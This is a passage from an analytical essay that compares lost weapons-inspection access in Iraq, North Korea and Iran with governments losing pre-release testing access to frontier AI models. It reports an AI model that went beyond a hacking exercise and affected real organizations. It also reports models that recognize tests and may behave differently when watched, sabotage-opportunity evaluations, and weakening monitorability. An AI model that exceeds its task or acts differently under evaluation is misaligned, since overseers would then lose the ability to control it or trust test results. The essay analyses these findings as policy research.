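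Jervis faults the analysts for not seeing that their confidence came largely from this general picture, with little of it coming from recent reports. They read ambiguous reports as signs of weapons because weapons were plausible, then counted those reports as further evidence. He says the evidence was strong enough to convict Saddam in a civil suit but not in a criminal trial. Had the analysts reasoned better, he thinks, they would still have judged that Iraq probably had active programs and a small stockpile of chemical and perhaps biological weapons, but with much less certainty.

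Jervis had worked as a consultant for the CIA, and his view is kinder to the agency than most. It is convincing on the old chemical and biological stocks, which even the skeptics believed existed, but less so on the nuclear program. INR looked at the same material and declined to say that Iraq had restarted the program. Jervis treats this as a difference of confidence, because INR never said the program had ended. But telling a policymaker that the agencies cannot make a compelling case is very different from telling them that Iraq "is reconstituting" its program.

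### Condition or trigger

Carnegie's objection shows that lost access rarely triggered a change in the estimates. The clearest exception is the biological estimate of August 1999. Each later increase followed a particular report, and without those reports the agencies might have kept saying for years that they suspected a good deal but knew little.

But the error could survive only because inspectors had lost access. While they were out of Iraq, nobody could visit the rocket factory or the vaccine institute, so a bad report that might have lasted weeks lasted years. This is less clear for the chemical stockpile. American analysts already believed in a hidden one in 1996, when inspectors were in the country, so continued inspections might not have changed their minds. Inspections would, however, have made it much harder to believe in large new production.

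Inspectors were back in Iraq from late November 2002, and political pressure explains what happened after that better than it explains anything earlier. Jervis suspects that once people in the agencies saw that their governments were committed to overthrowing Saddam, they understood that a reassessment would be unacceptable and stopped examining the evidence with much care. Rovner adds that both countries had published their conclusions, so changing them would have meant publicly admitting a mistake. Analysts who blamed every empty building on Iraqi deception might have ignored the inspectors even without that pressure. But Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, spent months trying to follow up on Sabri, and when one of his subordinates asked for a meeting at headquarters to review the new information, the reply was that it was no longer about intelligence but "about regime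 change."

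## Was the same inference right in North Korea and Iran?

Inferring a hidden weapons program after inspectors left was wrong in Iraq but would have been right in North Korea, which expelled inspectors in December 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb less than four years later. Iraq's case is therefore a poor reason to assume that a country without inspectors probably has nothing to hide. Iran's case is still open, because Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025 and outsiders do not know what has happened to its enriched uranium.

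### Plutonium that inspectors had already counted

Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its reactor at Yongbyon and stored the spent fuel under IAEA monitoring. Spent fuel contains plutonium, which a chemical plant can extract for bombs. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb, and the deal collapsed. That December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors.

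The CIA had long thought that North Korea might already have one or two bombs, from plutonium it had extracted before the freeze. The new worry was that North Korea would extract enough from the stored fuel for several more. This was a much easier inference than the ones about Iraq, because inspectors had watched the fuel for eight years. The agencies knew it existed, where it was and roughly how much plutonium it could yield.

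They were right. In January 2004 officials at Yongbyon showed a sample of plutonium metal to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. According to Hecker (2010), in *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, it came from the stored fuel, and North Korea later used that plutonium in a nuclear test. North Korea held its first test in October 2006 and five more by September 2017. Seismic stations abroad detected the explosions, so nobody had to infer any longer that the country had a bomb.

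Inspectors returned in 2007, when North Korea shut down the reactor during new talks. North Korea expelled them again in April 2009 and then extracted the plutonium from its remaining spent fuel. But it did not rush to make more, although an analyst might have expected it to. When Hecker visited in November 2010, the reactor was still shut, and workers had gutted the workshop that used to make its fuel. He kept his earlier estimate of 24 to 42 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four to eight primitive bombs.

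An analyst who assumed that North Korea's reactor had run at full production since inspectors were expelled would have overcounted by about one bomb, because the reactor could make only about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. British analysts made the same kind of assumption about Iraqi chemical agent, but their possible error had no such limit.

### Two thousand centrifuges under a blue roof

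The suspicion about uranium took longer to settle. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a centrifuge plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. North Korean officials denied it, including on each of Hecker's first six trips. By early 2007 the American agencies had only moderate confidence that the enrichment program was continuing. It was sensible to become less confident after several years without clear signs of a plant, even though the program was in fact continuing.

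In June 2009, North Korea admitted to enriching uranium. Hecker wrote for the American Physical Society that he had long believed it was doing some enrichment. But he expected to see a "couple of dozen" centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*. On November 12, 2010, his hosts took him to an observation window above two long halls and told him the halls held 2,000 centrifuges. He could not confirm that the machines were running, but the plant was far larger than he and most other analysts had estimated.

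Hecker had been in the same building in February 2008, when it was the fuel workshop. His hosts said they had begun converting it in April 2009, the month of the second expulsion, and had finished a few days before his visit. He noted that Iran had needed about 20 years to reach a similar scale. North Korea had therefore probably learned to build and run centrifuges at a site inspectors were not allowed to see, while they were monitoring the plutonium at Yongbyon.

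On the same trip Hecker saw a new reactor under construction, which analysts had already spotted in satellite images. They had not recognized the centrifuge plant at Yongbyon, although its blue roof, about 120 meters long, was visible from above. A reactor has a recognizable pit and containment vessel, while a centrifuge plant can look like any other industrial building. American officials made the opposite mistake at Al Furat in Iraq, where they took images of a repair shop as evidence of a nuclear program.

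The CIA was right in 2002 that North Korea wanted to enrich uranium. It was also roughly right about the scale. Hecker calculated that the plant he visited could make up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for a bomb or two, if its operators reconfigured it. The CIA's date looks about five years too early, and his hosts said this plant made only low-enriched fuel for the new reactor. But Hecker's greatest concern was that another plant existed elsewhere, and if one did, the CIA's date may have been more accurate than it looks.

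The suspicion also rested on more than North Korea's secrecy. Hecker cites research showing that North Korean specialists had trained at the laboratory of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology abroad, and that North Korea had been buying parts through companies in China. No source of comparable quality supported Curveball's claim about mobile factories.

The suspicion about North Korea's uranium was correct, but the confrontation over it ended the deal that had kept inspectors monitoring the country's plutonium. North Korea then made its first bombs from that plutonium. Nobody can know whether a gentler approach would have kept the plutonium in storage.

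### What it means to lose continuity of knowledge

Monitoring of Iran's nuclear program shrank in stages. In February 2021, almost three years after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit places a country has not declared as nuclear sites. It also stopped giving the IAEA early notice of new facilities and barred inspectors from the workshops that make and test centrifuges. In June 2022 it had 27 of the agency's cameras removed. Inspectors could still enter the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium.

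Continuity of knowledge keeps those measurements valid. Inspectors measure the material once, put it under a seal or a camera, and check on later visits that nobody has disturbed it, instead of weighing and analyzing every container each time. After a long gap in monitoring, they know only what the container held when they measured it.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its board, estimates Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms as of June 13, 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Weapons grade is about 90 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the stock, and the agency estimated the rest. A year later, the agency could not provide any information on the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts. It has not reported that any of the uranium is missing.

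News reports now call this uranium "unaccounted for," as UNSCOM did the 550 mustard shells, but the evidence that it still exists is much stronger. UNSCOM started from Iraq's own declarations and had to account for what was lost in a war and destroyed in secret. In Iran, inspectors had measured 98 percent of the material themselves. Uranium also lasts practically forever. The bombing could have buried or spilled some of it, but the IAEA and Western governments believe that most is intact, according to ThePrint. That inference is sound because it is based on a measured quantity and on what could have happened to the uranium since.

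Returning inspectors would find it harder to account for Iran's centrifuges than for its uranium. Finding about 440 kilograms of uranium would answer most of the question about the stockpile, but inspectors who found several thousand centrifuges still wouldn't know how many more existed, because nobody has had a reliable count of production since early 2021. Former officials told Furlong, in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, that success would depend on how much access inspectors got.

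### Eighteen months without access

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June 2025 it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume inspections, and by November inspectors had visited many of the sites that had not been bombed, according to the IAEA (2025). On November 20 the agency's board passed a resolution demanding more information, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. Iran's foreign minister said the resolution had disrupted cooperation, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement by then.

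The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, and inspections stopped. In early June inspectors visited the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. They had no access to any site that summer, and on September 9 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against the move and can veto any action there, so it will probably achieve little, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

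The IAEA's latest report, from November 13, singles out an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. Iran declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and the agency planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats think it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said in March that a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was probably stored there. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors again saw only Bushehr in the last quarter.

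### What governments make of the gap

The official statements are careful. In September the United States, Britain, France and Germany said in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. That is a true statement about what inspectors can check. The EU (2026) went a little further, citing concerns about possible diversion and saying that Iran had no credible civilian reason to accumulate so much highly enriched uranium. This is a fair argument about Iran's motives, but it was just as good before the inspectors left.

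Intelligence officials have made more specific claims, many of them about Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near the Natanz enrichment plants. Israeli intelligence believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into the site's tunnels in the autumn of 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal story. Israel National News' *US Assessment* (2026), citing CNN, reports that American officials think Iran plans to shelter its nuclear program there. Satellite images show more construction at the site in 2026 than in any earlier year (Bermudez, *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, 2026).

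The construction is better evidence than the tanker truck at al Musayyib. Trucks come and go, so analysts who take more pictures will see more of them even if traffic hasn't increased, but a new tunnel entrance is still there in the next image. The digging is good evidence that Iran is protecting something, but weak evidence that it has decided to build a bomb. A country whose nuclear plants have been bombed would want to put its remaining equipment under a mountain whether it was building a weapon, keeping the option open or protecting expensive machines from another attack.

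Some people who take the threat seriously seem to accept this distinction. Ben-Yishai (2026), in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain*, argues that an attack there would require proof of nuclear activity inside.

### Four departures compared

| Departure | Earlier record | Signs visible from outside | How access ended | What outsiders learned later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
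| Iraq, 1998 | Hid banned programs from inspectors until 1995 | Dual-use purchases, rebuilt sites, truck traffic | UN withdrew inspectors before US and British strikes; Iraq would not readmit them | No stockpiles, no revived nuclear program |
| North Korea, 2002 | Suspected of understating its plutonium; denied enriching uranium | Spent fuel of known quantity, seals removed | Expulsion, in a dispute over enrichment | Nuclear test in 2006 |
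| North Korea, 2009 | Had already tested a bomb | New reactor visible, centrifuges not recognized | Expulsion, after the UN condemned a rocket launch | 2,000 centrifuges; reactor still shut in 2010 |
| Iran, 2025 | Weapons program until 2003, according to the IAEA and Western governments | Vehicles at the Isfahan tunnels, digging at Pickaxe Mountain | IAEA withdrew inspectors during the bombing; Iran then refused access to bombed sites | Not yet known |

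Iraq, North Korea and Iran had all given inspectors reason to distrust them, so their earlier records hardly distinguish the cases. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* reports the claim about Iran's program before 2003, and ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) reports that inspectors also found traces of uranium at undeclared Iranian sites. A bad record justifies initial suspicion, but it doesn't show which of the suspicious countries has a program now.

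The physical evidence better distinguishes Iraq from North Korea and Iran. In North Korea and Iran, inspectors left behind nuclear material that they had monitored. In Iraq, the IAEA had removed all the weapon-usable nuclear material it knew of, and the remaining chemical weapons issue was a discrepancy in the accounts.

The reasons for ending access matter too, and Iran's account of them is partly right. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the American and Israeli attacks caused the alleged non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). But the board had found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material and activities on June 12, 2025, the day before the first bombs fell. The attacks do help explain why Iran has kept inspectors away since then. Its leaders may fear that inspection reports would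 help someone choose targets. Its president has also said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, so it can trade access in negotiations. The IAEA answers that no technical obstacle prevents a visit and that Iran has no right to suspend its obligations. That may well be correct, but it doesn't show what is in the tunnels.

How much a refusal should raise suspicion depends on how likely a country without a weapons program would be to refuse as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst sees a 50 percent chance that a country has a secret program. In peacetime, a country with a program might have a 30 percent chance of expelling inspectors, and a country without one a 10 percent chance. An expulsion should then raise the analyst's estimate to 75 percent. Now suppose foreign aircraft have just bombed the sites, and the chances of refusing access are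 90 percent with a program and 80 percent without one. A refusal should then raise the estimate from 50 percent to only about 53 percent.

The cases in the table show that a country may shut inspectors out with a bomb program or without one, but counting them would not show how often each happens. The cases are famous because they became international crises, one has no known outcome, and two involve the same government.

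When inspectors leave, a weapons program reliably becomes easier to start and harder to detect. For Iran in late 2026, that is a reason to plan for a possible secret enrichment plant, and the June 2025 measurements are a reason to believe that most of the uranium still exists. But another quarter in which inspectors see only Bushehr is almost no further evidence that Iran is building a bomb.

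## Who can test AI labs' models today, and what would be lost if they could not?

Iran is legally required to admit IAEA inspectors but still keeps them out of its bombed nuclear sites. The companies that build the most advanced AI models mostly have no legal obligation to admit testers. In the United States and Britain, they voluntarily let government testers examine their models. In September 2026, one of them withheld a new model from British testers, apparently because the White House had asked it to.

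### Washington and its own companies

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

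The figure of forty evaluations is useful but hard to interpret. NIST did not name the models, and outsiders don't know how many models the companies built in the same period or how long CAISI spent on each evaluation.

The government has added to this arrangement several times in 2026 without making the tests compulsory. A presidential order set up a voluntary 30-day review window for the models most capable of hacking, but gave the government no authority to approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies, the White House finished a framework for testing hacking abilities, which is also voluntary (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). It had still not published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework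 for testing AI models remains hidden*). At the end of that month, technology executives signed a voluntary plan to regulate themselves (Leong, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order in Leong's title also seems to have renamed CAISI, since British officials now refer to a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

On October 9 Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This is the nearest thing to a requirement that they allow testing, but a company can report an incident without letting anyone test the model.

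Calling cooperation with CAISI "voluntary" probably understates Washington's influence. Earlier in 2026, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A company that knows the government can do this has a strong reason to cooperate, but it can still choose which models to submit and when.

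### An ally that needs two permissions

Britain set up the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and leading companies have since let it test models before release. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years. Nearly all the most capable models come from American companies, so AISI depends on their goodwill, and it has turned out to depend on the US government's as well.

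On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and described this as existing policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld its Claude Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

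The interruption was short. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). By December AISI had published results from a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, so its access had clearly resumed.

AISI had also chosen to stop some testing that summer. In a hacking exercise, it had asked another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, as they usually did at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its control of internet access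 and began monitoring tests as they ran. It wrote in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work around October 1.

For part of September, British testing had stopped or shrunk for two unrelated reasons, one in London and one in Washington. An outsider who knew only that AISI had published no test of Mythos 5.1 could not have known which reason applied, or whether Anthropic had something to hide.

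### Europe's legal powers and the Paris Call

The European Union can demand access to models, which neither CAISI nor AISI can do. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to supply documents and information. If those are not enough, or if the Commission suspects a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, its AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for source code, and for access through the programming interface that customers use or by other technical means. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin to impose these fines in August 2026.

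The law applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, including American and Chinese ones. But it exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it barely covers models that a company uses only internally. A company could also avoid the law by not selling a particular model in Europe. Even a legal right to inspect depends on the willingness to enforce it, as Iraq showed when it kept inspectors out for four years despite its legal obligation to admit them.

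The Paris Call, which governments and companies signed on November 9, 2026, promises more testing but creates no new right to test models. Developers commit to support evaluations by qualified independent testers "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements." A company that lets no outside testers in could therefore argue that it is following its existing practice, just as one that already lets AISI in would be. The text is firmer in other places, where signatories agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and developers agree to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use.

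Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, among them Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*), which seems right for testing access.

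### What rivals can learn about each other

No public agreement lets American officials test an unreleased Chinese model, or Chinese officials test an unreleased American one, so each side has to work with what the other releases. The Americans and their allies have a large advantage because the leading Chinese developers publish many of their models as open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model and run it on their own computers. Testers who have the weights can remove the safeguards, examine the model's internal workings and repeat a test as often as they like, without asking the developer.

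Britain's AISI has used this to measure how far behind the Chinese models are. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI published its own evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025.

These results cover only the models Chinese companies have chosen to publish. If one of those companies kept a stronger model for itself or its government, the measured gap would be the same.

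Chinese testers have less access, because the best American models are closed. Outsiders can query these models through a paid account but cannot download them, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its service in China. A Chinese institute could get an account through an intermediary, but it would be violating the terms of service and testing the public version, with its safeguards on. It could also download American companies' open models, but those are not the most capable.

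According to *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), AISI keeps Britain in touch with both the United States and China. This may be useful in a crisis, but contact with another country's researchers is very different from examining its models.

### What a test delivers

Government testers get models earlier than ordinary customers do, and often with the safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse to help with, for example, a cyberattack. A refusal shows a tester that the safeguard worked that time, but not whether the model could have carried out the attack, so AISI tested Mythos 5 with the safeguards off.

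AI companies may also give testers a model's full written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before acting, though companies differ in how much they supply. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models, including a pre-release version of a Claude model, in simulations of an AI company. Each model worked as a research assistant and had chances to sabotage safety research. The testers had the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5, so they could see what GPT-5 did but knew less about why.

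Testers would also lose contact with the company's staff, which is harder to measure. When the Mythos 5 exercise went wrong, AISI published its account, Anthropic's researchers went through the records of the runs, and in October Anthropic published its analysis alongside an independent report. Testers who can ask an engineer why a model did something odd may clear up in an afternoon a suspicion that would otherwise last for months. The UN inspectors' interviews in Iraq served a similar purpose.

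Repeated testing also shows trends. AISI has tracked how easily an automated monitor can catch a misbehaving AI agent by reading its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. To detect this, AISI needed access to a series of models, mostly before their release.

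### What testers do not see

Testers mostly see the models that companies submit, much as the IAEA before 1991 mostly saw what Iraq declared. CAISI's and AISI's results would not reveal a model that a company built but never submitted.

Many of the most important events also happen before a company has a finished model to submit. Training takes months, and the company's staff may already be using early versions to write code or do research. In October the UK institute wrote that risks were now "emerging earlier, during AI development itself," but added that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers (AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026)). A test of the finished model shows how it behaves, but usually reveals very little about how the company trained it, what went wrong during development, or what the company did with it before the test.

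Test results also go out of date faster than UNSCOM's knowledge of Iraq, which was still partly useful after four years. Uranium under an intact seal stays as inspectors measured it, but a company can retrain a model the week after a test and release a version that may behave differently from the one testers saw. If open Chinese models do catch up with the best closed ones in four to seven months, a thorough picture of the most advanced models would be obsolete in less than a year.

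### Models that suspect a test

Even when testers have access to a model, it can recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If it behaves differently as a result, testers learn less about how it behaves in ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026), an outside evaluator, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in tests and behave differently once in use.

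AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. One test was an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model does what its developers and users intend. In 96 percent of runs, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Models' awareness of being tested has grown quickly. According to the essay *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 10 to 15 percent of behavioral audits, compared with 1 to 3 percent for the models before it. When Apollo Research examined early versions of a later model, Opus 4.6, it saw so much test awareness that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese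 AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found test awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The 96 percent figure is easy to overread, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and decide that it isn't, or conclude that it is and behave as it would anyway. Anthropic also had reviewers look at the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during audits and judge whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. They found this in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three recent models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

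AI models can behave worse in safety tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how AI agents responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one, and naming the wrong purpose reversed the effect. So a model may fail a safety test partly because it has wrongly inferred what the testers want. OpenAI could make this comparison because it has records of real use, which government testers generally lack.

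How much the awareness matters depends on how often the model suspects a test when nobody is testing it, which AISI's result does not include. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 5 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs, testers will see about two cases of misbehavior in 1,000 runs. That result will be accurate if the model is just as suspicious in its ordinary work, but badly misleading if it suspects a test in only 10 percent of that work, because it will then misbehave about 45 times in 1,000 real tasks.

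A model's awareness that it is being tested casts much less doubt on a finding that it can do something than on a finding that it can't. A model that breaks into a well-defended simulated network has shown that it has the skill, whether or not it knew it was being tested, but a model that fails may either lack the skill or have held back. Tests are therefore better at establishing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

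### If access ended

If AI labs stopped admitting outside testers, outsiders would immediately lose some knowledge of the models but keep a good deal of it, because the labs sell their models and have to show them to customers.

| What outsiders learn from | What would happen if testing access ended |
|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Nothing to test until release, if there is one |
| Versions without safeguards | Gone for closed models; testers could still remove safeguards from open ones |
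| Full written reasoning | Gone, apart from what the company shows its customers |
| Contact with the company's staff | Mostly gone |
| Released closed models | Still open to anyone who can buy an account |
| Open-weight models | Copies stay available, whatever the developer does |
| Companies' own safety reports | Could continue, but outsiders could check less of them |
| Incident reports to the US government | Would continue if companies obey the October instruction |
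| EU demands for access | Would remain for models on the European market |

Outsiders are in a much better position to assess released models than the agencies were to assess Iraq's weapons programs after 1998. Their position is not much better for models that companies use only internally, which may be the ones that matter most to a rival government. They could still count data centers and chips, but that shows how much computing power a company has, not what it has built with it.

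Testers would also lose track of trends. If AISI missed two or three generations of models and then regained access, it could measure the newest model but would struggle to tell when a change had happened or what had caused it. Inspectors in Iran would face the same difficulty with centrifuges.

The table assumes that customers can still buy the model, which was not true of Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic withheld the model from AISI, the company was offering it only to a set of American organizations, so British testers could not have gotten access by opening an account.

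## How could ending testing access lead to the same inference about AI?

A government whose testers could no longer examine a rival's AI models could repeat the mistake that American and British agencies made about Iraq. It would see purchases and construction that fit both a secret program and ordinary business, and it might take the lack of clear evidence as a sign that the rival was hiding the program well. This is an argument by analogy, and the two cases differ in important ways, so Iraq doesn't prove what governments would do about AI.

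Other writers have made parts of the argument. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (Buck, 2025) compares the two cases directly but discusses a different danger. Buck argues that the September 11 attacks strengthened a faction that already wanted to overthrow Saddam, and that an AI disaster could likewise strengthen people who already favor extreme policies. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) doesn't mention Iraq but describes something closer to the faulty inference. In his example, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

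### A year without testers

Suppose two rival states, Norland and Torvia, let a joint team test their most advanced AI models every three months. The United States and China have no public agreement like this, so the example assumes more access than exists today. The team's last report finds that Torvia's best model is useful in AI research but still needs people to direct it. Then two warships collide, and Torvia sends the testers home. Norland's leaders ask their intelligence agencies whether Torvia is secretly building AI that can do AI research by itself. Such AI might improve so fast that Norland could never catch up.

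The agencies had relied on the joint team, as the Americans had relied on UNSCOM, and made little effort to recruit their own sources in Torvia's labs. They had also long predicted that Torvia would race ahead once nobody was watching, much as American agencies had expected Iraq to restart its weapons work.

After a year, Norland's analysts have noticed that Torvia's companies bought 300,000 more AI chips than in the year before, and that electricity use rose sharply at three large computing sites. They have also seen a state laboratory hire several hundred researchers away from private companies, and Torvia's leading labs publish half as many papers as before. They have no reports of a secret program from spies, defectors or intercepted messages.

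The analysts could hardly miss that much new equipment. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, so 300,000 similar chips would draw about 390 megawatts. But the analysts want to know what the chips are running, and the extra electricity shows only that they are in use.

Each of the four signs has an innocent explanation. Torvia's companies may need more chips, and the power to run them, because they have more customers. The state laboratory may be working on medicine. Companies often stop publishing to keep their methods from competitors, and the crisis may have ended joint conferences with foreign researchers. An analyst who already expects a secret program can dismiss these explanations as cover stories. If a colleague objects that nobody has reported such a program, the analyst can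 answer, much as American analysts did about Iraq, that Torvia must be guarding it very closely.

The analysts write that Torvia "may be preparing to automate AI research, although we have no direct evidence." An aide who has to fit the week's intelligence on one page shortens this to "Torvia is preparing to automate AI research," much as the American agencies dropped their own "we believe" in 2002. The next estimate starts from the aide's sentence and assesses how far Torvia has got.

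### Two estimates from the same signs

When the testers left, two of Norland's analysts put the chance of a secret program at 20 percent. They now each assign a likelihood ratio to every sign. The numbers here are invented.

| Observation | First analyst's ratio | Second analyst's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| More chips bought | 2 | 1.2 |
| More electricity used | 2 | 1 |
| Researchers hired by the state | 2 | 1.5 |
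| Fewer papers published | 2 | 1.25 |
| No direct report of a program | 1 | 0.8 |
| All five multiplied together | 16 | 1.8 |
| Chance of a secret program | 80 percent | 31 percent |

The first analyst thinks each sign is twice as likely if there is a program, and treats the four signs as independent, so his odds of a program rise from 1:4 to 4:1. The second analyst doesn't count the electricity, because anyone who buys 300,000 chips will need power to run them. She thinks a growing AI industry would probably have bought most of the chips anyway. She also lowers her estimate a little because a real program would have had some chance of leaking.

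She may be wrong. If Torvia's cloud companies had gained no customers that year, the chip purchases would be much stronger evidence than she allows, and perhaps stronger than the first analyst thinks. The analysts disagree mainly about what Torvia would look like without a secret program, which they could partly investigate. For instance, if Norland's own labs had also halved their publications, the drop in Torvia would be very weak evidence of a secret program.

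Torvia's labs had published for years, so their missing papers are more like the gap in publications that Flyorov noticed in 1942 than like anything in Iraq. But companies have commercial reasons for secrecy that wartime physicists did not have.

### A company that refuses its own government

Officials could make the same inference about a company in their own country. Suppose an American developer stops submitting models to CAISI after a political quarrel. Officials notice that the company is renting more computing power and that its researchers no longer give talks, and they conclude that it has built something it doesn't want tested. They might be right, but the company might have stopped to protect trade secrets, to avoid delaying a launch, or because another part of the government asked it to, as apparently happened when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from British testers.

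Officials could check this suspicion much more easily than Norland could check its suspicion of Torvia. Courts and legislators can demand documents and question employees, and the company's customers can see much of what it makes. A mistake would also do less damage, because a government that suspects a domestic company will investigate or sue it rather than take military action.

Officials may be more likely to make the opposite mistake with domestic companies and believe too much of what they say about foreign rivals. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants had to judge whether to believe the timelines of an imagined Chinese crash program and the technical claims of an American company asking for government support. A company that wants public money gains if officials think China is close behind, much as Iraqi exiles gained if officials believed in Saddam's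 weapons. Its warnings could still be correct, but officials who had lost access to Chinese models would have fewer ways to check them.

### Where the AI case is worse

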